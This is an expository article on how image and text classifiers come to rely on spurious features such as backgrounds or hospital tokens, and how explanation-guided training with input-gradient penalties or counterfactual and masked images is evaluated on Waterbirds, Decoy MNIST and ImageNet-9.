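# Training classifiers with explanation-guided counterfactual or masked inputs to reduce reliance on spurious features

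## How classifiers come to rely on the wrong features, and how this is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "pneumonia" to a chest X-ray, "landbird" to a photograph, or "positive" to a film review. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are trained by adjusting their weights until their outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. Several features of an input may predict the label in those examples. A core feature, such as the shape of the bird in a photograph, determines the label. A spurious feature, such as a lake behind the bird, is only correlated with the label, and the correlation may not hold in photographs from another source.

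The problem goes by many names. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that the research communities working on it mostly cite their own members. One family of remedies feeds explanations back into training. An explanation here is a map or highlight showing which parts of an input matter, either to the classifier or to a person.

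### The hospital in the X-ray

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. A rule that ranks images only by hospital therefore reaches an AUC of 0.861. AUC is the chance that a random positive image gets a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

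The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from a third system, in Indiana. It also scored lower when tested on each training hospital separately (0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH), where information about which hospital an image came from is no help.

A second network, trained only to identify which hospital system an image came from, was right on more than 99.9% of the images from these two systems. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. But most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty, so painting over the token would not have hidden the source.

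Zech and colleagues then varied the link between hospital and pneumonia. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, always with 5% pneumonia overall. When each hospital had 5%, the trained network scored 0.739 on patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9% and the NIH had 0.1%, it scored 0.899 on patients from those hospitals and 0.641 on patients from Indiana. The Indiana set held only 39 pneumonia cases, so the size of the drop from 0.732 to 0.641 is uncertain, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is clear.

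Nothing went wrong with the training procedure in the ordinary sense. Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation, picks the weights θ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The loss ℓ is large when the output for input xᵢ is far from its label yᵢ. No term in this sum distinguishes a lung from a metal token, so the network can learn to use any feature that lowers the loss. The usual safeguard, a test set the network has not seen, doesn't reveal this problem if the set comes from the same hospitals, because the token predicts the label there too.

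*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed that a commercial tagging service recognised a cow on an alpine pasture but missed cows on a beach. The paper's main experiment used wildlife cameras, each fixed in one place. The classifier's error was 19.06% at camera locations it had trained on and 41.04% at new ones. Cropping the images down to the animal reduced these errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at new locations was still more than twice as high. Cropping removes most of the scenery, so something else, possibly lighting or camera type, must account for much of the remaining gap. A drop in accuracy at a new location is therefore weak evidence about which feature a classifier was using.

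### Why simple features come first

Classifiers often favour the spurious feature because it is simpler. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built images by stacking a handwritten digit on a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck, so either half gave the label. They measured reliance by randomising one half at a time. Randomising the digits reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Randomising the photographs had no effect on the networks' outputs, even though a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

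In another of their tests, the simple feature predicted the label correctly 95% of the time, while each complex feature did so 100% of the time. The networks still used the simple feature and reached only about 95% accuracy.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves, for a small case, that training can favor a spurious feature over the true rule. Each input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, which no linear rule can capture. The third value agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of examples. Under gradient descent, the weight on the third value grows exponentially fast. Once this feature classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, those examples contribute little further gradient, and the harder rule stays suppressed. As d grows, accuracy tends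 to 1 on examples where the shortcut works and to 0 where it fails.

The theorem needs λ to shrink towards zero as d grows, so it applies only when exceptions are very rare. Networks do better when exceptions are merely uncommon. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) found that simpler or stronger spurious features delay learning of the core feature. Given unlimited fresh examples, though, the network learned the core feature fully even when the two features agreed 99% of the time, but it did not forget the spurious one. They also found cases where a network learns both features at once, which is a problem for remedies that assume it always learns the shortcut first. The stacked-image results are also in some dispute. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisited the images with a spectral analysis and found that networks do respond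 to the photographs.

The amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training labels. The cost of a rule p is

L(p) + N · D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and D(p) is the number of bits the rule wastes per label. To invent some numbers: if a background rule costs 100 bits and wastes 0.2 per label, while a bird-shape rule costs 1,100 and wastes none, the shape rule only pays for itself beyond 1,000 / 0.2 = 5,000 examples. In their tests on coloured digits, the predicted switching points correlated with the observed ones at 0.976. More data is not a cure, though. With enough of it, the network moved on from the core feature to complicated spurious ones that predicted the training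 labels better still.

### Waterbirds, and three kinds of accuracy

Waterbirds is the standard dataset for testing whether classifiers rely on backgrounds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) assembled it from two existing collections in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto either water scenes (ocean or lake) or land scenes (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Each image is labeled waterbird or landbird. In the training set, 95% of each type of bird appear on the matching background and 5% on the other. In the test set, each type is split evenly between the two backgrounds.

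This gives four groups, one for each pairing of bird and background. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the training counts as 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water.

The table below is an invented illustration with rounder numbers, for a classifier that leans on the background without depending on it entirely.

| Group | Share of training set | Test images | Correct | Accuracy |
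|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 76% | 400 | 396 | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 4% | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Waterbird on water | 19% | 100 | 95 | 95% |

Weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training set gives an average of 97.1%, which is the accuracy we would expect on a test set from the same source. Without weighting, the classifier gets 871 of the 1,000 test images right, or 87.1%. This is an out-of-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on data where the link between background and label differs from training. It depends on the shift chosen, since a test with every bird on the wrong background would give 380 out of 500, or 76%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest figure in the last column, 60%. A classifier that used only the background would have a weighted average accuracy of 95%, an accuracy of 50% on the evenly split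 test images, and a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

The invented numbers are close to real ones. Sagawa and colleagues report that standard training reached 97.3% accuracy on average (weighted in the same way) and 60.0% on the worst group. The same network classified every training image correctly, including all the waterbirds on land, but what it learned from these exceptions did not carry over to new birds.

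The baseline also depends on how standard training is run. With a strong penalty on large weights, its worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%, and after a single pass through the data it was 6.7%, while average accuracy stayed above 93%. Much of a new method's reported 30-point gain over standard training may therefore come from the version of standard training used for comparison.

Measuring worst-group accuracy requires someone to label the background of every test image. Several rival methods also need such group labels during training. Explanation-based methods often instead need annotations that show where the relevant part of each image is.

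### Gradients and masks

A saliency map gives each pixel or word a score for how much it influenced the classifier's output. The simplest kind is the input gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to each input feature. Take a toy classifier with two features, x₁ for how much the bird looks like a waterbird and x₂ for how watery the background is:

p(waterbird) = σ(x₁ + 3x₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

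For an image with x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, the weighted sum is 2 and p is 0.881. The gradient is p(1 − p) times each weight, or 0.105 for the bird (x₁) and 0.315 for the background (x₂). Raising x₂ by 0.01 would therefore raise p by about 0.003, three times the effect of the same change in x₁.

For a more extreme image, x₁ = x₂ = 2, the sum is 8, p is 0.9997, and the gradients shrink to about 0.0003 and 0.001. The classifier still gives the background triple the weight, but the map is almost blank. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, acknowledge this weakness of input gradients far from the decision boundary. The weakness is one of faithfulness, meaning how accurately a map shows what the classifier uses. A map can look sensible to people and still be unfaithful.

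A mask is a binary map that marks parts of an input as relevant or irrelevant to the label. A person can draw one, for example as a box around a bird, or a program can produce it. Ross and colleagues use a 1 to mark an irrelevant feature, while *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, 2021) uses a 1 to mark a core feature.

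### Three ways for an explanation to enter training

Ross and colleagues penalised the saliency map by adding a term to the loss that grows when the input gradient is large on features marked irrelevant. In the toy example, with the background marked irrelevant and the simplest form of penalty, the first image would add 0.315² ≈ 0.099, multiplied by a chosen strength λ. Training can reduce this by shrinking the weight on the background, as intended. But with the same weights, the second image adds only about 0.000001 times λ, so a small penalty does not guarantee that the classifier relies little on the background.

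**Altering the inputs.** Instead of constraining the gradient, Chang and colleagues use the mask to make new training images. With r equal to 1 on the core region, x the original image and x̂ the infilling (the pixels that replace whatever is removed), the two recipes are:

- counterfactual input: (1 − r) ⊙ x + r ⊙ x̂
- factual input: r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x̂

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first recipe keeps the lake and replaces the duck, so the label "waterbird" no longer applies, and training discourages the network from predicting it. The second recipe replaces the lake but keeps the duck, so the label is still "waterbird".

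**Taking masks from the model itself.** When no one has marked any features, Ross and colleagues train a classifier, find the features with the largest gradients, and train another classifier with a penalty on those features. Repeating this yields a series of classifiers that use different features. The procedure does not distinguish core features from spurious ones, so an expert has to choose among the classifiers. Masks obtained this way can also be used to alter inputs, so this approach differs from the other two mainly in where the mask comes from.

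A counterfactual explanation is a small change to an input that makes a given classifier change its prediction. Unlike a counterfactual input, it doesn't require the true label to change. Suppose the smallest such change to a picture of a duck turns the lake into forest. The classifier now outputs "landbird", but the picture still shows a duck, which shows that the classifier relies on the background. If this picture were added to the training set with its correct label, it would be a factual input. The same procedure would have produced a counterfactual input if the change had turned the duck into a sparrow.

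### What to ask of each method

To test whether a training method improves accuracy when the link between a spurious feature and the label changes, researchers need a fairly tuned baseline and either a test set where that link differs from the training data or a measure of accuracy on the worst-performing group.

The direct way to test whether a classifier relies less on a spurious feature is to change that feature alone and see whether the predictions change, as Shah and colleagues did by randomising half of each image. A common substitute is saliency overlap, which scores how well the saliency map matches the region people marked as relevant. This score is only as reliable as the map is faithful to what the classifier uses, and it is especially doubtful when training has penalised that same map.

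Explanation-guided training can improve a classifier for reasons unrelated to the explanations. Ross and colleagues point out that penalising all input gradients, with no knowledge of which features are relevant, can improve generalisation by itself. Adding altered images also enlarges the training set, which may help too. Running the same method with masks that carry no information, such as random ones, shows how much of the improvement remains without the explanations.

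## Digits with decoy patches: penalising input gradients

Ross and colleagues tested their gradient penalty on handwritten digits with a planted spurious feature. They took MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of the digits 0 to 9, and put a 4-by-4-pixel grey patch in a random corner of each image. In the training images, the brightness of the patch is 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so a zero has a white patch (255) and a nine has a nearly black one (30). In the test images, the brightness is random.

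Ross and colleagues' small network reached 98% accuracy in training and 96% in testing on ordinary MNIST. On Decoy MNIST, which adds the patches, it reached 99.6% in training but only 55% in testing. Guessing would give about 10%, so the network had learned something about the shapes of the digits, but it often relied on the patch instead. When Ross and colleagues penalised the gradient on the patch pixels, test accuracy returned to the level of ordinary MNIST.

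### The loss

Their loss has three terms:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂Sₙ/∂xₙⱼ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ², where Sₙ = Σₖ log pₙₖ

Here pₙₖ is the probability the network assigns to class k for example n, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term is the cross-entropy, a common training loss that falls as the correct class gets more probability. The last term is weight decay, an ordinary penalty on large weights θᵢ that favours smoother functions.

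The middle term is the explanation penalty. The mask A has a 1 wherever feature j is irrelevant to example n. In Decoy MNIST, these features are the 16 patch pixels out of 784. Sₙ is the sum of the log probabilities of all the classes, and the penalty squares its derivative with respect to each marked pixel. An unannotated example has only zeros in its row of A and adds nothing to this term, so annotators can mark only some of the examples.

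A penalty could instead push up the gradients on relevant features. Ross and colleagues decided against this because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be. In many good models, they should be small for examples far from the decision boundary, where a slight change to the input should not alter the answer.

They also considered deleting the marked features, but kept them because human masks may be imprecise. A soft penalty lets the network use a wrongly marked feature if doing so lowers the cross-entropy enough to outweigh the penalty.

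The method uses input gradients as the explanation partly for speed, since the penalty needs a new explanation for every marked example at every training step. The main alternative at the time, LIME, perturbs an input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. On a laptop, LIME took 1.54 seconds per Decoy MNIST image and the gradient took 0.000045 seconds. At those speeds, a single pass over the 60,000 MNIST training images would take about 26 hours with LIME and about 3 seconds with gradients.

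### Which gradient to penalise

The penalty uses log probabilities because Ross and colleagues found that they performed best. Summing over the classes gave slightly more stable results than using only the predicted class. But the sum has an odd property, which a two-class example shows.

Take a logistic model with one marked feature x, so that p = σ(wx + b). The derivative of log p is (1 − p)w and the derivative of log(1 − p) is −pw. Their sum is

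∂S/∂x = (1 − 2p)w

With w = 3 and p = 0.88, this is −2.28, and its square is about 5.2. It is zero at p = 0.5 for any weight. The table compares it with two other choices, also at w = 3. The logit is the raw score wx + b that the model converts into a probability.

| p | Squared gradient of the probability | Squared gradient of the summed logs | Squared gradient of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0 | 9 |
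| 0.88 | 0.10 | 5.2 | 9 |
| 0.9997 | 0.000001 | 9.0 | 9 |

The gradient of the probability nearly vanishes when predictions are confident, and using the summed logs avoids this problem. But with two classes, the penalty then vanishes exactly at the decision boundary, where a small change to a spurious feature most easily flips the answer. The same happens with ten classes when each has a probability of 0.1, which is roughly where an untrained network starts. Cross-entropy then pushes the training examples away from that point, so it is hard to say how much this matters in practice. This analysis is derived from the formula, and neither Ross and colleagues nor the later researchers who changed the formula give it as the reason for their choice.

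They did change it, though. Chang and colleagues report that the summed-log form did not perform well in their experiments, and cite another group with the same experience. They penalised the gradient of the target logit instead, meaning the raw score of the correct class z_y:

λ Σⱼ (1 − rⱼ)(∂z_y/∂xⱼ)² / Σⱼ (1 − rⱼ)

The factor 1 − r selects the background pixels. Dividing by their number makes the penalty an average, so a large background doesn't by itself produce a large penalty.

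Simpson, Dutil and colleagues introduced this version in *GradMask* (2019), a short paper on medical scans. They drew a mask around each lesion and penalised the gradient of the "unhealthy" output everywhere outside it. They also proposed a contrast version, which penalises the gradient of the difference between the "unhealthy" and "healthy" outputs. They argued that a feature that changes both outputs equally does no harm, because only the difference between them separates the classes.

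Suppose a scanner mark raises both outputs by 4 per unit of brightness. The diagnosis doesn't change, yet the single-output version penalises a gradient of 4, while the contrast version has a gradient of 0. Now suppose the mark lowers the "healthy" output by 3 per unit and leaves the other unchanged. The diagnosis shifts, but the single-output gradient is 0, and only the contrast version has a gradient to penalise, of size 3.

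The evidence for GradMask is weak. Simpson and colleagues compared its contrast version against training without a penalty on four scan datasets, using 64 or 128 training images each and 20 random seeds. With the penalty, mean AUC rose from 0.809 to 0.836 on liver scans, from 0.776 to 0.783 on pancreatic tumours and from 0.864 to 0.877 on heart scans, but fell from 0.826 to 0.798 on brain tumours. Most of these differences are no bigger than the spread between seeds, and the experiment tested overfitting on small samples, not performance on scans from a different hospital.

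### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Researchers normally choose a setting like λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best validation accuracy. On validation images with digit-coded patches, accuracy would probably be highest with no penalty.

Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ₁ until the cross-entropy and the explanation penalty are about the same size, which in most of their experiments meant a value of 1,000. When they varied λ₁, test accuracy was highest where the two terms were similar in size, and a λ₁ ten times larger or smaller made little difference. With a far larger λ₁, the cross-entropy becomes negligible and the network does no better than guessing.

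The rule's main advantage is that it needs no unbiased data, but it is only a rule of thumb. It balances two numbers at the start of training and does not show whether the network has stopped using the patch.

### Flowers, tumours and coloured squares

Ross and colleagues made the Iris-Cancer dataset by combining two others. Each of its 100 rows joins four measurements of an iris flower to 30 measurements of a breast tumour, with one flower species always paired with one tumour class. A network trained on this data averaged 92% accuracy over 350 random splits into training and test sets. When the researchers removed the iris measurements from the test rows, accuracy fell to 81%. A network trained with a penalty on the four iris columns had nearly identical accuracy with and without them.

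The dataset also provided a small test of faithfulness. The drop to 81% shows that the unpenalised network used the iris columns, and its input gradients were large there. But LIME identified only one important feature, which was in the tumour half. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that this may be an unusually bad case for LIME, which works best when it can blank out a few meaningful parts of an input.

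Their third dataset consists of 5-by-5 images in four colours, and either of two rules is enough to determine the label. In class 1, the four corner pixels share a colour, and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all have different colours. In class 2, neither is true. The network learned the corner rule every time they retrained it. When they marked the corners as irrelevant, it switched to the top-row rule.

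The switch took about 1,000 annotated examples, or 5% of the dataset, but only 50, or 0.2%, when the researchers put annotated examples into every training batch. This is probably because, with 0.2% of examples annotated, a random batch of 256 contains no annotated example about 60% of the time, and the penalty is then absent from that step. The switch was also gradual. Over a wide range of settings the network used a mixture of both rules, so a penalty that is somewhat too weak leaves the spurious feature partly in use.

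Masks could also reduce the amount of training data needed. When Ross and colleagues marked everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. Marking only the corners lowered accuracy when the training set was small. They suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn, since three different colours can occur in 24 arrangements, while four matching corners can occur in only four. The penalty stopped the network from relying on the corner rule, but the network still needed enough examples to learn the top-row rule.

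### Searching for other explanations

Ross and colleagues' search without annotations uses each network's largest gradients to build the mask for the next. They often set the cutoff at 67% of the largest gradient for an example. The mask grows with every round, and the search ends when accuracy falls or the gradients stop changing.

On the coloured squares, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had noisy gradients and low accuracy, which is consistent with the dataset having only two rules. On Iris-Cancer, the first network relied on the Iris features, and later networks had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy.

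On Decoy MNIST, one extra round of training restored ordinary test accuracy without anyone pointing out the patch. By the last round, however, some networks had begun to use the patch again.

They also tried the method on messages from two internet newsgroups, one on atheism and one on Christianity. The words with the largest gradients changed from round to round and mostly remained plausible. Training accuracy mostly stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable.

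Someone still has to choose among the networks. In these experiments, test accuracy on unbiased data showed which round had produced the good network. A user without such data would have to judge from the gradients. Ross and colleagues note that gradients on single pixels can be hard to interpret.

### The penalty as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

New papers now mostly use the 2017 penalty as a baseline. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) penalises the largest gradient in a small neighbourhood of each training image, because the gradient at a single point describes only its immediate surroundings. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) compares the 2017 penalty with a method that penalises the network's sensitivity along a direction in an internal layer. This direction corresponds to the artefact, and finding it requires only labels for which images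 contain the artefact.

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, alternate between training the network to fit the labels and training it to bring its internal features for the whole image closer to those it computes from the relevant part alone. They trained on small sets of drawings and bird photographs. Among other things, they tested whether a network trained on triangles pointing up or down could classify pentagons cut from such triangles.

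| Test | Measure | Standard training | 2017 penalty | Best new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST (Ghitu and colleagues) | Worst group | 22.4% | 85.4% | 94.7% |
| Skin lesions with coloured patches (Ghitu and colleagues) | Worst group | 51.7% | 63.0% | 78.2% |
| The same skin lesions | Average over groups | 82.0% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| Skin lesions with an added black circle (*Ensuring Medical AI Safety*) | Circle added to all classes | 28% | 51% | 76% |
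| Endoscopy images with an added timestamp (*Ensuring Medical AI Safety*) | Timestamp added to all classes | 62% | 82% | 96% |
| Pentagons, after training on 50 triangles (Tao and Shokri) | Accuracy | 71.3% | 59.6% | 83.3% |

When there is a definite artefact to suppress, the older input-gradient penalty still beats standard training by a wide margin, and newer methods beat the penalty. Each of these papers is promoting its own method, so the last column deserves some caution.

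The pentagon result is different, because the triangles have no planted decoy and the mask only marks the relevant region. Across their datasets, Tao and Shokri found that the penalty rarely improved on training with labels alone. Their explanations are that penalising wrong reasons doesn't necessarily teach the right ones, and that the two parts of the loss can pull the weights in opposite directions, which stalls training.

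The skin lesion results lend some support to the first explanation, since the penalty raised worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy by almost ten points. Ghitu and colleagues also measured how much the gradients could vary under small changes to the input. After training with the penalty, this figure was close to zero for both the coloured patches and the lesions. A network can satisfy the penalty in this way, by responding weakly to everything in the image.

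They also raise the possibility that weight decay accounts for much of the improvement. On Decoy MNIST, the accuracy they got from the 2017 penalty dropped quickly when they moved weight decay away from its tuned value, but did not change with the share of training images that had masks. Weight decay can't fully explain the 2017 result, since Ross and colleagues used the same weight decay with and without the masks, and the masks still raised test accuracy from 55%. But they did not try stronger weight decay without masks, which is the comparison needed to separate the effect of weight decay from that of the masks.

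A more recent successor comes closer to such a control. In *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026) use an image generator to change the backgrounds of training photographs. They compare each photograph before and after the change to get a mask of the altered pixels without manual annotation, and penalise the gradient of the target logit with respect to those pixels.

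On Waterbirds, training on the edited pictures gave 71.4% accuracy, and adding the penalty raised this to 80.7%. Both runs used the same pictures, so extra data cannot explain the gain. These are overall accuracies and do not directly measure performance on the worst group.

Nagano and colleagues also checked whether the content of the mask matters, though on a different task, locating the bird in a photograph. The score was 62.3% with no penalty, 65.1% with correct masks, 60.5% with random masks, and 61.1% when they penalised the gradient over the whole image. On that task, at least, general smoothing did not produce the improvement. Training with the penalty takes moderately more memory and time because the loss already contains a gradient, so training has to differentiate twice. Memory use rose from 10 to 14 gigabytes and the time per pass from 140 to 150 seconds.

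Decoy MNIST and Iris-Cancer were much easier tests than most real problems. The researchers knew the spurious feature, it occupied its own pixels or columns, and the masks covered all of it. Anyone who knew this much could blank out the patch instead, and Tao and Shokri recommend removing known spurious features as more effective. The 2017 experiments established that a penalty on explanations can change which rule a network learns, but they gave no reason to prefer the penalty to deleting the feature.

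That preference depends on how well the penalty works with imperfect masks, which Ross and colleagues did not test. Nagano and colleagues found that growing or shrinking their masks by up to 30% lowered performance on Waterbirds by less than one percentage point. The neighbourhood penalty of Ghitu and colleagues was harmed most by masks that extended onto core features. Some spurious features have no location to mark. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* includes chest X-rays in which the spurious feature is the brightness of the whole image. It reports no result on these for the 2017 penalty because no mask could separate the brightness from the lungs.

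## Animals on altered backgrounds: replacing the object or its surroundings

Deleting a spurious patch from the corner of a digit image is easy, but deleting the whole background of a photograph works badly. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built a dataset called ImageNet-9 by sorting photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle. They trained one network on ordinary photographs and another on objects surrounded by black, then tested both on objects pasted onto backgrounds from a different class. The network trained on ordinary photographs got 48.8% right. The one trained on black backgrounds got only 33.0%, probably because its training images had no real backgrounds from which it could learn to ignore them.

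Chang and colleagues keep the ordinary photographs in the training set and add altered copies.

### Two altered copies of each photograph

Let x be a photograph, x_cf its counterfactual copy, with infilling in place of the object, and x_f its factual copy, with infilling in place of the background. The network trains on all three, and the loss has a term for each:

L = −log p(y | x) − log(1 − p(y | x_cf)) − log p(y | x_f)

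Here p(y | ·) is the probability the network assigns to the photograph's original label y. The first and last terms are ordinary cross-entropy. The middle term is large when the network still predicts the original label after the object has been removed. If the network assigns "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 on a picture of an empty lake, the term is −log 0.1 = 2.30. At a probability of 0.1, the term is 0.11.

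Chang and colleagues tried two other versions of the middle term. The first pushed the network towards equal probabilities for all classes when the object was removed, but did little to remove the background's influence. The second pushed it towards equal probabilities for all classes except the original, and also did worse than the version they chose.

With only two classes, any picture not labelled "waterbird" must be labelled "landbird", so the chosen term trains the network to label the empty lake "landbird". Each lake photograph then appears once intact with its true label and once without its bird with the opposite label, which means the lake alone no longer predicts the class.

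This fails if the infilling leaves a visible trace. The network can then learn that a lake means "waterbird" in an untouched photograph and "landbird" in one with a trace. That rule gives a low training loss, but the network still relies on the lake in every real photograph.

### What to put in place of the removed pixels

Chang and colleagues compared several kinds of infilling on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water scenes. They split the test images into 2,897 with matching backgrounds and 2,897 with flipped ones. Standard training gave 98.4% accuracy on the matching images and 76.1% on the flipped ones. The table shows the accuracy on flipped backgrounds when they added each kind of altered image separately to the training set.

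| Infilling | What replaces the removed pixels | Object replaced | Background replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | A uniform mid-grey | 81.9% | not reported |
| Noise | Smooth random colours with fine noise on top | 73.2% | 80.7% |
| Shuffled | The region's own pixels in random order | 71.7% | 79.6% |
| Tiled | Copies of the largest background rectangle that avoids the object | 81.6% | not reported |
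| Generated | A plausible background from a pretrained image generator | 85.6% | not reported |
| Adversarial | The original pixels, each nudged in the direction that most raises the loss | not applicable | 69.3% |

Three of these methods lowered accuracy on flipped backgrounds compared with no alteration. Replacing the bird with noise lowered it by 2.9 points, replacing the bird with shuffled pixels by 4.4, and making adversarial changes to the background by 6.8.

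Visible traces may explain why noise and shuffling failed, and Chang and colleagues conclude that removing the object works best when the infilling looks natural. But grey infilling helped, even though a grey hole is just as visible as a noisy one. The grey and tiled results also varied a lot, with standard deviations of 4.9 and 3.6 points over three runs. Chang and colleagues advise trying every kind of infilling, which requires some test data with misleading backgrounds.

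Xiao and colleagues avoided generated infilling when they built ImageNet-9 because a generator might learn to fill in a flower by adding an insect, which would leave an insect in a picture meant to have none.

The shape of a masked region can also reveal the object's class. Xiao and colleagues trained and tested a network on images with the object blacked out along its outline, and it reached 70.9% accuracy. When they blacked out a rectangular box around the object instead, accuracy was 54.3%, compared with 11.1% for guessing. The extra background visible around an outline may explain part of the difference, but a dog's silhouette is clearly informative.

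This is a serious flaw in a counterfactual image, because the silhouette is a core feature and the loss would train the network not to use it. Chang and colleagues therefore removed the whole box around the object when they made counterfactual images for ImageNet-9. They used exact outlines for the factual images, where the object is supposed to stay recognisable. Boxes also leak a little information about the class through their size. A network that Xiao and colleagues had trained only on objects against black got about 23% right on pictures where a box-shaped hole replaced the object.

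### Gains and costs on Waterbirds

Used alone, Chang and colleagues' saliency penalty, which they applied to the gradient of the correct class outside the bird, raised flipped accuracy from 76.1% to 77.6%. Label smoothing, a standard technique that makes training labels slightly less certain and uses no masks, reached 78.7%. On this test, using masks through the penalty gave no measurable advantage over label smoothing.

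Altering the images helped much more. Training on generated counterfactual images together with noise-filled factual ones gave 89.6% accuracy, and adding the penalty raised this to 90.6%. Accuracy on matching backgrounds fell from 98.4% to 94.8%.

The combined method gains 14.5 points on images with flipped backgrounds and loses 3.6 on those with matching backgrounds, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 20% of images have flipped backgrounds. In the Waterbirds training set 5% do, so standard training would be better for a user who expects new photographs to resemble that set.

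Chang and colleagues also used early stopping with a balanced validation set, in which backgrounds do not predict the bird, so some unbiased data helped determine when training ended.

### ImageNet-9: accuracy and reliance come apart

ImageNet-9 has 5,045 training and 450 test photographs per class. Xiao and colleagues also made versions of the test photographs by cutting out each object and pasting it onto a background from the same class, a random class, or the next class in a fixed order. If "bird" follows "dog" in that order, every dog in the last version appears on a background from a bird photograph.

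Chang and colleagues also tested reliance on the background directly, by measuring how much the probability of the next class rose when only the background changed.

| Added to standard training | Original photographs | Same-class backgrounds | Next-class backgrounds | Rise in next-class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.0% | 71.0% | 47.5% | 10.1 points |
| Saliency penalty | 82.5% | 71.4% | 48.5% | 9.9 points |
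| Object replaced, generated infilling | 80.5% | 68.7% | 50.0% | 7.4 points |
| Background replaced, shuffled pixels | 83.5% | 73.8% | 53.3% | 9.2 points |
| All three | 81.9% | 72.5% | 55.5% | 6.8 points |

Shuffling the background improved accuracy more than any other single method but barely reduced reliance on it. It also raised accuracy on the original photographs, where the background helps. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the network training on more pictures of each object, which would help it recognise objects in general. Replacing the object reduced reliance on the background much more but improved accuracy less.

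A gain on mismatched backgrounds does not by itself show that a network has stopped using the background. Chang and colleagues did not report a run with misplaced masks, which would have shown how much of the gain from shuffling depended on the masks marking the object's location correctly.

They also varied the amount of training data. The altered images helped at every size they tried, but the advantage narrowed when they added ImageNet photographs without bounding boxes, because they could not make altered copies of those.

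### Do pasted test images give altered training images an advantage?

The mismatched test images and the factual training images are both cut-and-paste pictures. One of Chang and colleagues' methods replaces the background with a tiled one from another class, which is how Xiao and colleagues built the test sets. Chang and colleagues left this method out of the ImageNet-9 comparison because they considered it unfair to include.

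Xiao and colleagues' results show how large the advantage might have been. When they trained only on objects with random backgrounds, accuracy rose from 48.8% to 71.1% on next-class backgrounds but dropped from 86.0% to 73.2% on original photographs.

Leaving out this method does not remove the whole advantage, because a network trained on shuffled backgrounds has also seen objects with roughly cut edges. The same-class test roughly shows how much this matters, since its images have cut edges but helpful backgrounds. Shuffling raised accuracy there by 2.8 points, compared with 5.8 points on next-class backgrounds. About half of the 5.8-point gain therefore seems unrelated to resisting a misleading background.

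Resemblance between training and test images can also reduce accuracy. Training on counterfactual images with tiled infilling lowered accuracy on same-class backgrounds from 71.0% to 58.8%, probably because the network learned to classify tiled dog scenery as "not a dog" and was then tested on images of dogs against tiled dog scenery.

### Saliency overlap is a poor guide to accuracy

Chang and colleagues measured saliency overlap by treating each pixel's saliency as a prediction that the pixel belongs to the object, then computing the area under the precision-recall curve. Standard training scored 48.8 out of 100 on Waterbirds with flipped backgrounds. The strongest penalty they report for this test raised the overlap to 57.7, the best of any method compared, but lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 72.4%. Training on generated counterfactual images left the overlap almost unchanged at 48.4 and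 raised accuracy to 85.6%.

The result on ImageNet-9 was similar. A strong penalty produced nearly the same overlap on next-class backgrounds as shuffling (61.2 versus 61.6), but accuracy was 45.9% with the penalty and 53.3% with shuffling.

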